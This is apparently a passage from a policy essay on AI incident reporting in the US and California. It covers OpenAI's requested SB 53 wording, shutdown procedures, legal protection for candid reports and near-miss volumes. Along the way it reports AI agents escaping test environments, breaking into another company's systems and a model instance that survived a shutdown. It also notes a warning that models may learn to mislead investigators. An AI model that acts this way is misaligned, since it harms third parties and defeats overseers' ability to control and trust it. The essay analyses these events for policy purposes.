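GovAI wants investigations to be independent, but few organisations can do the work. Critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). They ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Such firms know how to reconstruct a break-in but may know less about why a model attempted one, so a good investigation probably needs both kinds of expertise.

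Insurance could pay for some of this. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that leading developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by those it insures. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and fund safety research. Because each member would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have a financial reason to look closely at what went wrong. But the reviewers would work for the developers' competitors, and members would share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings private. An insurer could supplement a public investigator's work but would be a poor replacement for it.

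The two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, propose independent verification organisations. These organisations could also investigate incidents, but only if the law gave them the incident files and required them to open an inquiry. They would add little after release if their work ended once a model had passed its tests. A federal reporting duty weaker than California's would not replace the state duty, so developers could have to file two reports.

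### California's proposals and OpenAI's request

California has already passed two laws on outside checks. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026 the state proposed further measures. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a new state report recommends wider incident reporting, required safety standards and verified procedures for companies to shut down their models. It also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Four outside experts advised on the report, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

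The requirement for verified procedures responds to a failure in July, when OpenAI shut down the running versions of its research model but missed one.

A shutdown order is harder to use well. The state would have to weigh the harm from a model against the losses to everyone who relies on it, usually with less information than the developer has. The order also couldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded. And unless companies have to report early, the state may not hear of the emergency in time. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too soon can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Wider reporting eases that dilemma by producing evidence. Reporting should come first because the state needs that evidence before it can use a shutdown power well.

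OpenAI had asked for changes to SB 53 three months earlier, and was the first major AI lab to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

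The table shows how this wording, the current SB 53 and the federal definition each apply to events from earlier in the story, some of which are invented.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's added wording | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test build a message board and reach the internet | Only if this is deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if it could lead to a break-in | Yes |
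| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| A model in testing files visa applications | No | No | Yes, if "significant" |
| A released freight agent logs in to a port's system (invented) | No | No, because the model is not in training or evaluation | Yes, if "significant" |
| Spies use a released coding agent | Probably not | No | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights (invented) | Not until someone is hurt | No | No |
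| A triage tool's bad advice leads to a death (invented) | Probably not | No | No |

OpenAI's wording would close the gap exposed in July but little else. The federal definition covers many more incidents in which agents act on their own, but it excludes harm that people cause with a model. A reporting law based on the federal definition would therefore need separate triggers for misuse, theft and dangerous advice.

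Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports an expert's suspicion that the request would also hold back competitors. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It says the safeguards it now wants the law to require have taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research at great cost. A smaller company might struggle to pay for them. However, SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so start-ups would have much less to fear if the legislature kept that limit for the new duties. Whatever OpenAI's motives, monitoring would very probably have caught its agents.

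### Should a candid report be usable in court?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawmakers can deal with this problem in four main ways.

| Protection | What others may do with a report | Who favours it | Main weakness |
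|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody may punish or sue the company over the incident | Companies that expect lawsuits have most to gain | Victims lose compensation, and a careless developer escapes |
| Partial safe harbour | Authorities or courts may not use the report itself, or must reduce penalties, but other evidence remains usable | GovAI, as a pilot; Kolt and colleagues, for liability that arises from taking part | The report still shows opponents where to look |
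| Confidentiality | Officials may read and use it, but the public may not | California, New York and Illinois | The attorney general may still use it against the company |
| No protection | Anyone who obtains it may use it | Plaintiffs and prosecutors have most to gain | Companies report less, and more vaguely |

Without protection for candid reports, a developer can expect to lose less money by staying silent. Suppose it finds that its agent got into another company's systems, and nobody outside knows. It expects lawsuits to cost $20 million if the facts come out, and thinks there is a one in four chance that someone else will discover them. Reporting would cost it $20 million. Staying silent would cost an expected $5 million, plus a quarter of any fine for failing to report. Even if SB 53 covered the incident, its maximum fine of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence only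 to $5.25 million.

Silence would cost more than reporting only if the fine exceeded $60 million, or $20 million if a safe harbour halved the legal cost of reporting. A state that wants to keep its fines small therefore has to offer more protection or get better at finding incidents itself. Where reporting is voluntary, there is no fine for silence, so the safe harbour would have to bring the cost of reporting below $5 million for reporting to be the less expensive choice.

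Companies do not always reason this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in 2026 without any promise of immunity. Trajectory Labs published its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, and Epoch published a separate account. Neely thinks the certainty that the other would publish kept each of them honest. That is plausible, but it requires a victim who knows about the incident, and most of the incidents OpenAI kept private may have had no such victim.

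Opponents of protection can also cite those private incidents, which California learned of through an investigation, not by offering OpenAI a safe harbour. But the investigation also led to a lawsuit, and other developers have now seen that disclosure can have that result. One case cannot show whether the lawsuit will make companies more careful or only less willing to disclose incidents.

Full immunity for companies that report incidents would go too far. The FAA decided that its original waiver for pilots did, and people harmed by AI often have no recourse except the courts. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies only from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Under a rule like this, a victim could still sue over the break-in and demand the logs, but could not use the company's report as an admission of fault. Reports that are late, knowingly false or about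 a risk that managers had knowingly accepted should get no protection.

Even this would leave companies nervous, because a lawyer who has read a report knows which logs to ask for. Lawmakers could also ban the use of leads from the report, but courts would then spend a lot of time deciding where each piece of evidence came from. Keeping the report confidential as well is probably simpler.

Reports of near misses deserve stronger protection than reports of incidents that cause harm. When nobody has been hurt, there is no victim to compensate, so a promise not to use the report against the company gives up very little. Companies also have the least reason to write these reports. The protection would need to lapse if harm emerged that the company knew about or should have found, because otherwise companies would file serious incidents as near misses.

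Only Congress could offer this protection throughout the United States, because California can restrain its own attorney general but not those of the 49 other states. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is a partial precedent. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years. A similar protection for AI would have to cover events that involve no cyberattack, such as the visa applications.

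### Would near misses bury the important reports?

Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. If developers had to report all of them, the few that mattered might go unnoticed. OpenAI's alert of 27 June got little attention even inside the company.

Reading the reports would be manageable. If there were 5,000 escapes over 13 weeks, there would be about 385 reports a week, and five people could read them all if they spent half an hour on each. NASA's reporting system for pilots handles several times as many.

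Recognising the important ones is harder, but the rules can help. Developers could report at once if an agent reached an outside system, deceived its monitors or coordinated with other agents in ways nobody intended. For everything else, they could send a monthly count of each type of fault and the number of runs. Officials could then calculate a rate, which they can't do from the news databases or OpenAI's total of 80. If the rate rose suddenly, they would have reason to ask for the files.

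These proposals will not work well until companies count the same things. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that transparency will be unreliable without standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. The severity scale that the federal agencies have postponed is therefore more urgent for near misses than it looks.

### Open models and small agent builders

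Matias and Zhang raise a more basic objection in a memo on New York's RAISE Act. The law, like California's, applies to developers of models that took a great deal of computing power to train, but an agent's danger also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, and no company's servers would record what such a worm did. By early 2026, people had also downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments.

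If a two-person company builds a bookkeeping agent on a downloaded model and the agent empties a customer's bank account, the model's developer may never hear of it. The company might not know that anyone collects such reports, and it has a strong incentive to blame the bank's software.

Matias and Zhang propose extending reporting along the whole supply chain and making it easier. A small builder could use a short common form, and the companies that host models and agents could pass on patterns they see across many customers. Risk criteria based on a system's independence, setting and tools would exempt a hobbyist's chess program but cover the bookkeeping agent. Matias and Zhang also want strong rules on conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

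This would cover only honest builders. Someone who releases a worm will not report it, so the first report has to come from a victim or from the authorities that already deal with cyberattacks. Those reports would describe the damage but often not the model behind it. Investigators may not be able to rely on the agent's own account either, since Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test and investigate them, and that there is no reliable scientific method to prevent this.

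The gap is still a weak reason to exempt the largest developers from a duty to report near misses. They train the most capable models, and they have the staff and logs to explain how an agent got past its limits. If they shared their findings, a small builder could use them to check its own agent before anything went wrong.
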